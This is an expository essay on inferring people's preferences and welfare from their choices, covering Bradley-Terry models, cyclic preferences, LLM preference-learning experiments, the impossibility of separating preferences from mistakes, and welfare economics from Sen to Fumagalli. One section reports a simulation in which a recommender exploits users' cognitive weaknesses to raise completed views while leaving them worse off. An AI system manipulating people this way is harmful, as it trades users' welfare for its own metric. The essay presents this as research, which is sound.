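Any fitted model of this kind is coherent, whatever the user did. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of such methods, notes that Bradley–Terry satisfies a demanding condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Language models' own choices violate this condition when they favour X over Y and Y over Z 70% of the time but X over Z only 60%. A developer who finds no cycles in the fitted scores has learned nothing about the user, because the formula rules cycles out.

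Real users may well have cyclic preferences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) lists several experiments that reported them, though researchers have disputed how common they are. Cycles can arise when options differ in several respects and a different one stands out in each comparison. Someone comparing three films might choose between the first and second by length, between the second and third by cast, and between the first and third by mood.

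### When the fitted order is wrong

The fit can also reverse a user's preferences when her majority choices contain no cycle. In an example of Xing's, a person who thought carefully would rank A first, B second and C third, and she picks the better option most of the time in every pair. With 100 comparisons of each pair, his numbers come to roughly this:

| Pair | Wins for the better option | Wins for the worse option |
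|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

A has 120 wins in total, and B has 40 + 88 = 128. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by total wins, so B scores highest at about 1.10, followed by A at 0.99 and C at 0. The model would recommend B, even though she prefers A and usually picks it over B.

Xing's explanation is that people pay more attention to some differences than others. C's faults might be obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. He writes the log odds for a pair as

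$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better she would judge one option to be after full reflection, $\beta$ is how much of that difference gets through to her choice, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer shown. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the scores are merely stretched or squeezed and the order survives. If it varies, the order may not.

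A user who picks each of two answers half the time may find them equally good, or she may have missed a serious flaw in one of them. Her choices alone can't distinguish a small difference that she sees clearly from a large one that she barely sees, since both give the same $\beta\Delta$, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. Even if $\beta$ were known, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of choices needed to tell which option she would favour on reflection.

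Response times might help show how strongly a user prefers one option to another. Xing reanalysed 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a task with a known right answer. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Response time therefore carried some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice carried almost none. Judging angles is very different from judging advice, but many services already record how long people take.

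Xing's other case study suggests that giving each option a single score may lose little in practice. He took votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models, and kept 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The votes were more cyclic than sampling noise would explain ($p = 0.008$), so he could reject the idea that any set of scores fully explains them. But the best set lost only about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The evidence of cycles also weakened when he counted ties as half wins. The votes came from many people, so the cycles may come from pooling them, and one user's choices could be more or less cyclic.

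Researchers have built models that allow for cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) argues that a single score imposes a total ordering that human judgements may lack, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each comparison into a part that fits one consistent ranking and a cyclic part. Such a model can describe an inconsistent user more accurately, but a company that adopts one can no longer cite the coherence of the learned preferences as a reason to think the model benefits her.

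### The ranking depends on when the system samples

The user with the documentaries and short clips picked the documentary in 40 of 50 early-evening choices and 10 of 100 late-night ones. A system that ignores the time of day sees 50 documentaries and 100 sets of clips, so it puts the clips ahead by

$$\ln\frac{100}{50} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Now suppose she opens the service 100 times in the early evening and 50 times late at night, and chooses at the same rates as before. She picks the documentary 80 times early and 5 times late, or 85 times out of 150. The documentary is now ahead by ln(85/65), or about 0.27, so the learned ranking has reversed even though her behaviour at any given hour hasn't changed.

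If a fraction $f$ of the logged choices come from the early evening, she picks the documentary at a rate of $0.1 + 0.7f$, which exceeds one half when $f$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. Anything that moves $f$ across that threshold, such as a new job with different hours or a notification that the service sends every night at eleven, changes which option the system infers she prefers. A larger sample with the same mix of hours only increases the system's confidence in the same ranking.

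An engineer can add the time of day to the model, which then scores the documentary above the clips by ln 4 (about 1.39) in the early evening and the clips above the documentary by ln 9 (about 2.20) late at night. The new model predicts her choices much better, but it gives the service two coherent rankings and no way to tell which one to satisfy when they conflict. Behavioural welfare economists have proposed several rules for this problem.

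Language-model assistants have the same difficulty with many more features than the time of day. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) points out that the same person may want different answers when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. She describes several ways to fit an assistant to one user. A developer can split the reward into a universal part and a personal part, train a small set of extra parameters for each user, or put the user's past interactions into the model's context window, the text it reads before answering. Splitting the reward still gives each answer one number, so the coherence is still built in. An assistant that works from past interactions in its context has no explicit utility function, so researchers have to test what it has picked up.

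### A test with invented customers

It is hard to test whether a language model has learned a real person's preferences because nobody knows that person's true preferences. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, therefore simulated customers with preferences they specified. They calculate what a customer would buy (simulate), show a language model some of those purchases and ask it for recommendations in new situations (recommend), and compare the recommendations with what the customer would have chosen (evaluate).

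Each customer has 100 dollars to divide between two assets. One pays out in state A and the other in state B, and the two states are equally likely. The prices change each round. Buying equal amounts of both assets guarantees the same payout in either state. Putting everything into the cheaper asset gives the highest average payout but has a 50% chance of paying nothing.

The customers' preferences follow a model of disappointment aversion that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. If $x_{\max}$ is the larger of the two possible payouts and $x_{\min}$ the smaller, then

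$$U = \frac{1}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\max}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{2+\beta}\right)u(x_{\min}), \qquad u(z) = \frac{z^{1-\rho} - 1}{1-\rho}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ measures ordinary risk aversion. When it is higher, an extra dollar adds less to a payout that is already large. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much extra weight the customer gives to the disappointing outcome, and here it has nothing to do with attention. At $\beta = 0$ both outcomes count equally. At $\beta = 0.5$ the worse one gets a weight of 0.6, and the customer buys equal amounts of the two assets unless one costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other. Customers with a negative $\beta$ give more weight to the better outcome and are called elation seekers.

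Kim and colleagues simulated customers with $\beta$ between −0.9 and 0.9 and $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.95. They gave each language model a history of 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 past choices, without mentioning the utility function, and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets. They repeated this 30 times for each customer and history.

They scored the recommendations in three ways:

- the distance between the recommended purchase and the customer's best one, as a fraction of the size of the best one;
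- the difference in the share given to the cheaper asset;
- the "welfare loss", which is the fraction of the customer's utility lost by following the advice.

They also worked out which values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ best explained the recommendations, to see which part of the customer's preferences the model had learned.

With no history, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return. For a typical customer, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.45$, five past choices brought the average distance between its recommendations and the best purchase below 5%, and 125 choices brought no further improvement. As this customer's history grew, GPT-5's estimate of their risk aversion moved towards the true value, but its estimate of their disappointment aversion stayed at about zero. Its recommendations were much worse for some other customers. For several with $\rho = 0.2$, it ended up recommending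 roughly equal amounts of both assets across a wide range of prices, even after 125 examples of them choosing differently.

The main results compare the error after 125 past choices with the error after 5.

| System | Quality of recommendations | Learning of risk aversion | Learning of disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Little change for most customers, better for extreme elation seekers | Better when risk aversion is high | Little improvement for most customers |
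| Gemini 2.5 | No better or worse for most, better at $\beta = 0.9$ | Weakest near $\beta = 0$ | Better when it is high |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Better for most customers | Better for most | Better for most |
| Support vector regression | Better for all customers | Better almost everywhere | Better for most, much worse for some extreme elation seekers |

Kim and colleagues used support vector regression, a standard statistical method, as one of three benchmarks. For most customers, its welfare loss with 125 choices was less than 5% of its loss with 5 choices. So the choice histories contained information that GPT-5 and Gemini failed to use.

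The comparison between the language models is less clear than it looks in the table. A ratio of errors measures improvement, not accuracy, so a model that did well after five choices has little room to improve. Missing a $\beta$ of 0.1 is also a small mistake for the typical customer, since it changes the weight on the worse outcome only from 0.52 to 0.50. And companies have since replaced all three models. But the experiment does show that a language model can give sensible-looking financial advice and still fail to adapt to the person it is advising. Economists' consistency scores for a model's own choices, such as the CCEI, wouldn't reveal this failure.

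### What "welfare loss" measures

The formula for the third score is

$$\text{welfare loss} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\frac{|U(x_j) - U(y_j)|}{|U(x_j)|},$$

where $x_j$ is the customer's best purchase on budget $j$ and $y_j$ is the recommended one. The function $U$ is the same one that generated the customer's choices in the first place. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the advice gives the customer as much preference satisfaction as possible, and nothing else about her can affect it.

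Kim and colleagues state that, in the standard economic framework, choices reveal preferences, so advice that improves welfare must fit the pattern in the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this assumption preference matching, and the experiment relies on it without testing it. For an extreme elation seeker, with $\beta = -0.9$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the best purchase puts almost the whole budget into the cheaper asset, which leaves her with almost nothing half the time. A model that recommends this purchase has a welfare loss of zero. It would get the same score if a real person chose this way because she misunderstood the odds or had a gambling problem.

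The percentages are also hard to interpret. The zero point of a utility function over gambles is arbitrary, so the same bad advice to a user with the same preferences can lower utility from 10 to 9 or from 100 to 99, depending on the zero point chosen. The formula gives a loss of 10% in the first case and 1% in the second.

Equating welfare with preference satisfaction does no harm for an invented customer, because her utility function defines her completely. It becomes a problem when a firm uses the method on its clients. Kim and colleagues say that the method can handle noisy or even systematically biased behaviour, as long as the evaluation uses the client's observed choices. With that evaluation, however, a system that reproduces a client's mistakes gets a perfect score.

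### Separating preferences from mistakes

To avoid treating a user's mistakes as preferences, a system has to work out which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this, even if the system knows exactly what the user would do in every situation.

In a simplified version of the viewing log, the user always picks the documentary in the early evening and the clips late at night. At least five explanations of her choices fit this log perfectly.

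| What she prefers | How she chooses | Best option for her late at night |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary early, clips late | She picks what she prefers | Clips |
| Documentary at both times | She gives in to tiredness at night | Documentary |
| Clips at both times | She picks what she thinks she ought to watch, until she is too tired to care | Clips |
| Clips early, documentary late | She always picks what she likes least | Documentary |
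| Neither | She follows the clock | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which contains her preferences, and a planner $p$, which turns preferences into behaviour and contains all her biases. Observers see only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

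Other gaps in what we can learn from behaviour are less serious. Behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, but that scale is arbitrary. If the person is rational, observing her in enough different environments can remove other ambiguities, though this may not work when her rationality is unknown.

When several explanations fit the data, statisticians usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring the user's preferences from her behaviour. The explanation in which she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does is about as short as a description of her behaviour, since it adds only the instruction to take the action with the highest reward. The explanation in which she wants the opposite and always does what she wants least adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account is longer, because it has to specify each of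 her biases and its strength. For example, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The paper's claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and its results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the basic result doesn't depend on the conjecture or that assumption. The paper compares this result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise.

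Economists study a version of this problem in which the person's beliefs are also uncertain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how behaviour depends on rewards, on beliefs about what each action leads to, and on how heavily the person discounts the future. Researchers usually can't recover all three from behaviour, so they assume some in advance, often the discount rate. When they can safely assume the reward, as with a player who simply wants to win the game, they can infer the beliefs instead.

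### How much has to be assumed

People often agree in their everyday judgments of each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a system needs few such assumptions and people can supply them by labelling some examples.

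This reply is fairly strong. Two very modest assumptions, that people care about what they watch and that they don't usually pick what they like least, rule out the last two accounts in the table. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods based only on behaviour need strong assumptions, and describes studies that use tasks where the goal is already known. One study estimates a driver's skill by assuming that he doesn't want to hit obstacles. Once a system has learned how someone makes mistakes, it can use that knowledge in cases where the goal is unknown.

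A person's mistakes can even help a system learn her preferences, if it knows what kind of mistakes she makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward she values more, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she wants, so a system that knows she is over-optimistic can learn her preference.

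But the first three accounts in the table are the ones that matter to a video service, and they are harder to choose between. If the service assumes that tired people make more mistakes, it will conclude that she prefers documentaries. If it assumes that people are most honest about their tastes when they are too tired to impress anyone, it will conclude that she prefers clips. Both assumptions are short and plausible, and neither follows from her log. Lyngs and colleagues complain that Armstrong and his co-author don't say what the right assumptions are, and suggest that one alternative is to ask the user for them. That also assumes that what she says about her choices is more reliable than the choices themselves.

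Even a correct assumption is easy to apply badly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that give less weight to every response in a situation where people tend to be biased, because these methods also discount the unbiased responses. If the service gave less weight to all her late-night choices, it would also discount the 10 nights in the original log when she picked the documentary despite being tired.

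Whoever makes these assumptions decides part of what the system counts as the user's preferences. *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* observes that when programmers correct a bug in such a system, they often add their own preferences. A company that claims to have learned what its users really want should therefore be able to state which assumptions it used to separate preferences from mistakes, and why they are reasonable for those users.

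### A recommender that exploits mistakes

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, use a simulation to show what can happen when a system learns both and pursues a goal of its own. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and its goal is to have her watch the video to the end. Every video has five features related to her preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on her irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The user has a matching set of ten numbers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the video's tricks and the ones she is susceptible to, she watches the whole video with probability

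$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}.$$

Watching the video is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to her, and doing something else is worth 0. Tricks make her more likely to watch but add nothing to the video's value.

Suppose one video matches her preferences perfectly but has few of the tricks that work on her, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.8$. She will finish it 45% of the time, and it is worth 10 to her. A second video matches her preferences less well but has more of those tricks, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$. She will finish it 78% of the time, although it is worth −5 to her. A recommender that maximises completed views will choose the second video.

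In a simulation of 150 users, a recommender given both their preferences and their irrationalities got its video watched about 77% of the time on average, and left users with an average reward of about −2.4. An aligned recommender, which always chose the video closest to the user's preferences, got its video watched only about 46% of the time, but its users had an average reward of about +3. The first system ranks all 1,000 videos in a complete and transitive order and predicts what a user will watch as well as anyone could, but its users would have been better off doing something else.

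Gorman and Armstrong built the conflict into the model, so the simulation can't show how often real recommenders harm people. The negative sign also depends on the number 10 in the reward formula. With 15 instead, both systems would benefit their users on average, but changes like this don't remove the aligned system's advantage.

They conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, and that systems should learn values directly. Their results suggest that a system's goal matters at least as much as the kind of knowledge it has. A recommender that began with only the user's preferences did the least harm of the systems that maximised completed views. But it learned her weaknesses from which videos she finished, and her reward fell as it did so.

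## When preferences are good evidence of welfare

Suppose a recommender has none of these problems. It has an accurate record of how one user ranks everything it could offer her, her ranking contains no cycles, and it always offers her the option she ranks highest. Whether this benefits her depends on how preferences relate to welfare. Welfare economists had to take a position on that question long before recommender systems existed.

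### Why economists measure welfare by preferences

Nineteenth-century utilitarians hoped to add up people's happiness, but nobody knew how to compare one person's happiness with another's. From the 1930s, many economists gave up on these comparisons and relied on preferences instead. An economist can call a change an improvement without measuring anyone's feelings if some people prefer the result and nobody prefers the way things were before.

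Most policies leave somebody worse off, so governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for a policy and subtracts what it costs. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, explain that this method assumes that willingness to pay indicates what people prefer and that the satisfaction of those preferences measures their welfare.

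A mistaken belief can distort the estimate of welfare under both assumptions. For example, a town of three people might consider adding a mineral to its water for $40. One resident would pay $30, another $20 and the third nothing, so the scheme appears to have a net benefit of $10. But the first resident wants the mineral only because she wrongly believes it will cure her arthritis. Without that belief she would pay nothing, and the scheme would show a net loss of $20.

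There are other reasons to rely on preferences. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, the philosopher Gil Hersch mentions that preferences may be easier to measure than other things and easier to handle mathematically, and that relying on them may show more respect for people's autonomy. A democratic government might also think it should do what people want. But Hersch points out that none of this makes preferences a better measure of well-being. A company may likewise have good reasons to give users what they prefer even when this doesn't benefit them.

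### Constituting welfare and indicating it

Preference satisfaction theorists hold the constitutive reading, on which getting what they prefer is itself good for a person, even if they feel nothing and never learn of it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, hoping that the stranger would recover from an illness, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, the preference is satisfied, and an unrestricted version of the theory implies that Parfit's own life has gone better.

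On the evidential reading, a preference indicates what is good for someone in roughly the way a high temperature on a thermometer indicates a fever. Holding the thermometer against a lamp raises the temperature it shows without making the patient ill. Similarly, the first resident's preference for the mineral was misleading evidence of what is good for her. Satisfying it does nothing for her arthritis, so she gets no benefit.

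Some economists avoid the issue by using "welfare" as a technical term for a position in someone's preference ranking. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as writing that economists deem one policy better for an individual than another exactly when she would choose it, given the opportunity. Hausman thinks economists are mistaken to make such claims. If a company uses the word this way, its claim that a product improves welfare means only that users get what they would choose, and nothing about how their lives go could count against it. The "welfare loss" that Kim and colleagues calculated for their simulated investors is a measure of this kind.

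### Consistency depends on aims

Amartya Sen objected to purely internal tests of consistency in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Statements such as "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other on their own, but two choices conflict only given some view of what the person is trying to do.

Sen's best-known example is a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Write $x$ for taking nothing, $y$ for the first apple and $z$ for the second. He chooses

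$$x \text{ from } \{x, y\}, \quad \text{but } y \text{ from } \{x, y, z\}.$$

This breaks the standard condition that an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. But the guest's choices are reasonable, because he wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one.

New options can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the extra option. An observer who knew only the options and the choices would wrongly see an inconsistency in both examples.

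### Consistent choices and false beliefs

In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the health insurance choices of 23,894 employees at a large US firm and found people choosing plans that were worse for them. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how much of the medical bills the employee had to pay. Nearly every plan with a low deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying) was financially worse than an otherwise identical plan with a higher one, however ill the employee became.

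As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose one plan has a $500 deductible and a $1,600 premium, while another has a $1,000 deductible and a $1,000 premium. Both insurers pay everything above the deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the $500 deductible | Total cost with the $1,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $2,100 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,100 | $2,000 |

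The first plan costs at least $100 more in every case. Economists say that the second plan dominates it.

Most of the employees chose dominated plans, and their extra spending came to about 24% of the premiums they paid. No attitude to risk or expectation about future illness could justify the choice. Lower-income employees were more likely to make this mistake, and most employees who made it didn't switch to a cheaper plan the following year. Follow-up experiments with hypothetical plans suggested that most people didn't understand what they were buying, although an employee might have had a good reason to avoid a high deductible, such as not wanting to find $1,000 at short notice.

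An employee who always prefers a lower deductible has a transitive ranking, with $500 above $750 and $750 above $1,000. A recommender that described each plan by its deductible would learn this ranking easily and predict her choices well. We can see the mistake only if we calculate the total costs and assume that she would rather keep her money. That assumption is extremely safe, but it is still about her aims, and Sen's point was that we need an assumption of this kind.

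### Concern for others

Even a fully informed person may choose something that isn't best for her. In Hersch's example, a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry and that this isn't good for her.

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two motives for such choices, sympathy and commitment. With sympathy, another person's situation affects your own welfare. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, stopping the torture also helps you. With commitment, the torture doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it, even if acting leaves you worse off. A choice made from commitment is therefore not a reliable guide to the chooser's own welfare.

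Suppose two people each give $50 to a famine appeal. The first has been losing sleep over the famine and feels better afterwards. The second feels no better, but thinks she ought to give. Their bank records show the same donation, so a system that learns from those records will infer the same preference for both, even though only the first donor has clearly gained anything for herself.

Sen argued that the claim that the second donor must have served her own interests too, since she chose to give, is true only by definition. He complained that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He wrote that someone who didn't distinguish between these might be consistent in all her choices and still be a bit of a fool. He suggested describing a person by several rankings, together with a ranking of those rankings that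 shows which she would morally prefer to act on.

A learned utility function is a single ordering of the kind Sen criticised. If a customer pays extra for fair-trade coffee, a shopping service may be right to recommend more of it, because she wants it and the growers may benefit. But the service can't use the extra money she pays to measure how much better off she is.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

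The social theorist Jon Elster discussed adapted preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Hersch takes three cases from Sen: a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, who might all judge that their lives are going well.

A job site could easily have such a user. Suppose a woman applies only for part-time cleaning work because employers have turned her down for everything else. Her applications are consistent, she knows what the jobs involve, and she is choosing for herself. The site learns to show her cleaning jobs, and she is pleased with them.

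Asking her whether she is satisfied might not help, because her standards may have adapted along with her choices. Hersch uses Sen's cases to criticise life-satisfaction surveys, and the same worry applies to star ratings. *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech platforms*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises user feedback on similar grounds. It recommends Sen's alternative of looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, which their observed behaviour only partly shows.

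Some adapted preferences are still good evidence of welfare. A footballer who loses the use of a leg and comes to love chess has adapted to a narrower set of options, and chess may be very good for her. Adapted preferences can also be good evidence about the options a person has. If the woman on the job site prefers the employer who pays on time, she is almost certainly right, but her preferences are poor evidence about the jobs she has stopped considering.

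### The evidential view and its conditions

Hausman and McPherson want to keep the economists' method without the theory of well-being behind it. They argue that a person's preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for her if

1. she is concerned with her own interests, and
2. she is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them.

Hersch separates the second condition into two parts. A person needs true beliefs about her options, and she needs to be competent at judging what they would do for her. The employees with dominated plans had false beliefs. The woman on the job site may have true beliefs about the jobs she sees and still be a poor judge of what would be good for her. The person who gives away her sandwich is informed and competent, but she isn't trying to benefit herself.

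An economist who doesn't claim to know what welfare is will find it hard to tell whether someone is a good judge of it. Hausman answers that we can rely on platitudes, for example that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. We can know that arsenic is bad for people without settling the dispute between hedonists and objective list theorists.

Hersch points out that if platitudes tell us what is good for people, we could use them directly and ignore what people choose. He therefore suggests a more charitable interpretation. We use platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust their choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as whether to make school uniforms from cotton or polyester. A grocery service might reason in the same way. If a customer reliably avoids foods that make her ill and buys foods she enjoys, her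 choice between two breakfast cereals is probably good evidence of which is better for her. It would be much riskier to extend that trust to her choice of pension.

### How reliable, and compared with what?

The two conditions don't specify how good the evidence has to be. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some other sense our best evidence.

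A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a user prefers the better of two options 70% of the time, and nothing else favours either option. Learning that she prefers A makes it 70% likely that A is better for her. Now suppose an independent test, which is right 90% of the time, favours B. The odds that A is better become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.26,$$

which is a probability of about 21%. Her preference is still evidence, but the system should recommend B if its aim is to benefit her.

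If she preferred A on three occasions, and each choice had an independent 70% chance of being right, the probability that A is better would rise to about 93%. But if an employee picks the same dominated plan three years running because of the same misunderstanding, the second and third choices add no information about which plan is better for her. A long and consistent record can therefore make a company far too confident that it knows what is good for a user, even though the record is excellent evidence of what she will choose next.

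Hersch's own objection is that the evidential view supports other measures just as well. People are often good judges of how their lives are going, so life-satisfaction surveys are evidence too. So are measures of how people feel from moment to moment. All these measures usually agree with preferences, but when they disagree, the evidential view gives no reason to favour preferences.

One of his examples is a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' evaluations of the procedure had almost no correlation with its length (0.03), but a much stronger one (0.67) with the average of their mean pain over the last three minutes and their worst pain at any point. For example, a six-minute procedure with pain at 8 throughout has a total of 48. Adding three minutes at 2 raises the total to 54 but lowers the score under the patients' rule from 8 to 5, so they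 would prefer the longer procedure.

A hedonist will say that these patients prefer what is worse for them, but someone who thinks memories matter may disagree. Hersch concludes that a policy-maker facing such a conflict has to adopt a theory of well-being, decide on practical grounds, or give up on promoting well-being.

That seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion, because in many cases every serious theory gives the same answer. None recommends paying at least $100 more for the same medical care, for example. But it is a good objection to a company that measures clicks because they are cheap and then treats them as better evidence of benefit than users' reports. The evidential view gives clicks no such priority.

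### A defence of the constitutive view

Roberto Fumagalli thinks philosophers have given up on the constitutive view too quickly. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, he distinguishes three versions of it. They hold that welfare consists in satisfying

- a person's actual preferences,
- the informed preferences she can form from accurate information and careful judgement, or
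- the ideal preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

He defends only the second. Actual preferences are too often mistaken. Ideal preferences are those of a person with unlimited knowledge and intelligence, who might be so different from the real person that her preferences would be weak evidence of what is good for the real one.

In Fumagalli's theory, preferences count as informed only if they meet conditions of both consistency and information. Both conditions come in degrees. Some inconsistency is allowed, and how much information a person needs may depend on who she is and what she is choosing. But he agrees with earlier writers that neither condition alone ensures that people prefer what is better for them. So even on this theory, a company that has shown only that a user's preferences are coherent has not shown that satisfying them benefits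 her.

Hausman and McPherson make the most direct objection, which is that preferring X to Y doesn't make X better for someone, no matter what conditions we place on the preference. Fumagalli makes two replies. First, a preference theorist can accept that many different things make a life go well. For example, she may think that friendship is good for its own sake, but that it is good for a person because that person has an informed preference for it. Second, cases such as preferences about strangers, or preferences whose satisfaction we never hear about, are difficult in themselves. Switching to another theory doesn't remove the disagreement about them, and most everyday preferences aren't like this.

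He also objects to the evidential view because it is hard to establish that preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without a theory of welfare. The view offers little guidance where the two conditions fail, or where nobody can tell whether they hold. Hausman himself has acknowledged that the conditions often aren't both met.

This criticism is fair, but the positive case for the constitutive view is weaker. Fumagalli supports his conditions by arguing that people who satisfy informed and consistent preferences tend to get better results, such as achieving their goals or avoiding sure losses. We should expect this if informed preferences are good evidence of welfare. The argument doesn't show that welfare consists in satisfying them, and Hausman and McPherson could accept all of it.

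The two views do disagree about commitment. Suppose the second famine donor is fully informed and still wants to give. On the constitutive view, she is better off when the money reaches the appeal, unless the theorist excludes preferences of this kind. On the evidential view, her preference is little evidence of her own welfare because she wasn't pursuing it. For most of what a commercial service recommends, though, somebody has to find out on either view whether the user knew what she was choosing.

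### Testing the conditions in a recommender

A recommender's logs rarely show whether a user is choosing for herself. She may be buying a gift, or playing a cartoon to keep a child quiet. The company can ask who an item is for, or give members of a household separate profiles. It can also vary the part of an offer that affects other people. If customers pay extra for fair-trade coffee but not for the same coffee without the certificate, the extra doesn't measure what they get out of drinking it. The company would still have to ask them how much of it comes from sympathy and how much from commitment.

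Whether users are well informed is easier to test by experiment. Suppose an insurance site selects 1,000 customers who are looking at a plan with a low deductible, and shows a random half of them a table of total costs. If 450 of the 500 customers without the table buy the plan, but only 200 of the 500 with it do, then about half of the customers were relying on a mistaken belief that the table corrected. Any site that already runs randomised tests of its page designs could run this experiment. The result would be a minimum estimate of how many customers were misinformed, since some won't read the table.

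Other evidence can help, such as the studies Fumagalli mentions that ask people factual questions about their options, track their eyes to see which options they looked at, or record whether they would repeat a choice. A recommender could ask a sample of viewers how long they expected to watch before they started, or whether they would pick the same film again. If most wouldn't pick it again, the first choice was poor evidence of their welfare, even though the system predicted it correctly.

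Competence varies between users and between products. People who buy coffee every week learn quickly whether they like it, but people who choose a pension may not find out whether they chose well for thirty years, when it is too late to choose again. Age also matters, since a seven-year-old may know exactly which videos she wants and still be a poor judge of which are good for her. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that children use recommender systems regularly, yet little is known about whether the suggestions they get suit them.

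The user who picks documentaries in the early evening and clips late at night could meet both conditions each time, so the conditions don't determine which of her two rankings to follow.

### Testing the conditions in a chat assistant

An assistant has an advantage over a recommender because users tell it things. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) observes that people form preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves, and explores natural language as a way to represent those preferences. Users can also explain their reasons and beliefs. If a user writes that she wants the lowest deductible because she is often ill, an assistant can calculate her costs under both plans and ask whether she still wants it. If she changes her mind, her first request was evidence of a misunderstanding. If she says she understands but couldn't find $1,000 in a bad month, the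 assistant has learned a reason for her choice that her purchase history would not show.

A user may also reveal her motives. For example, a user who asks for a flat near her mother may explain that she would rather live elsewhere but feels she should help. The assistant should still look for flats near her mother, because that is what she asked for, but it can't report the result as a gain in her own welfare.

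But people leave a great deal out, and an assistant that supplies most of the facts may also introduce errors. If it wrongly tells a user that the low-deductible plan is cheaper, her request for that plan will look well reasoned. Comparing her beliefs with what the assistant told her would only confirm the mistake, so they need to be checked against an independent source. An assistant can also change the preferences it is trying to learn.

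A user who prefers short answers is a good judge of whether they save her time, so her ratings of length are decent evidence of what suits her. But someone who asks for help with a tax return usually can't tell whether the answer is correct, so she may give a confident wrong answer five stars. A company could check for this by having accountants review a sample of the answers and comparing their verdicts with users' ratings. If users rate wrong answers as highly as right ones, their ratings don't show that they are getting good tax advice, however consistent the ratings are.

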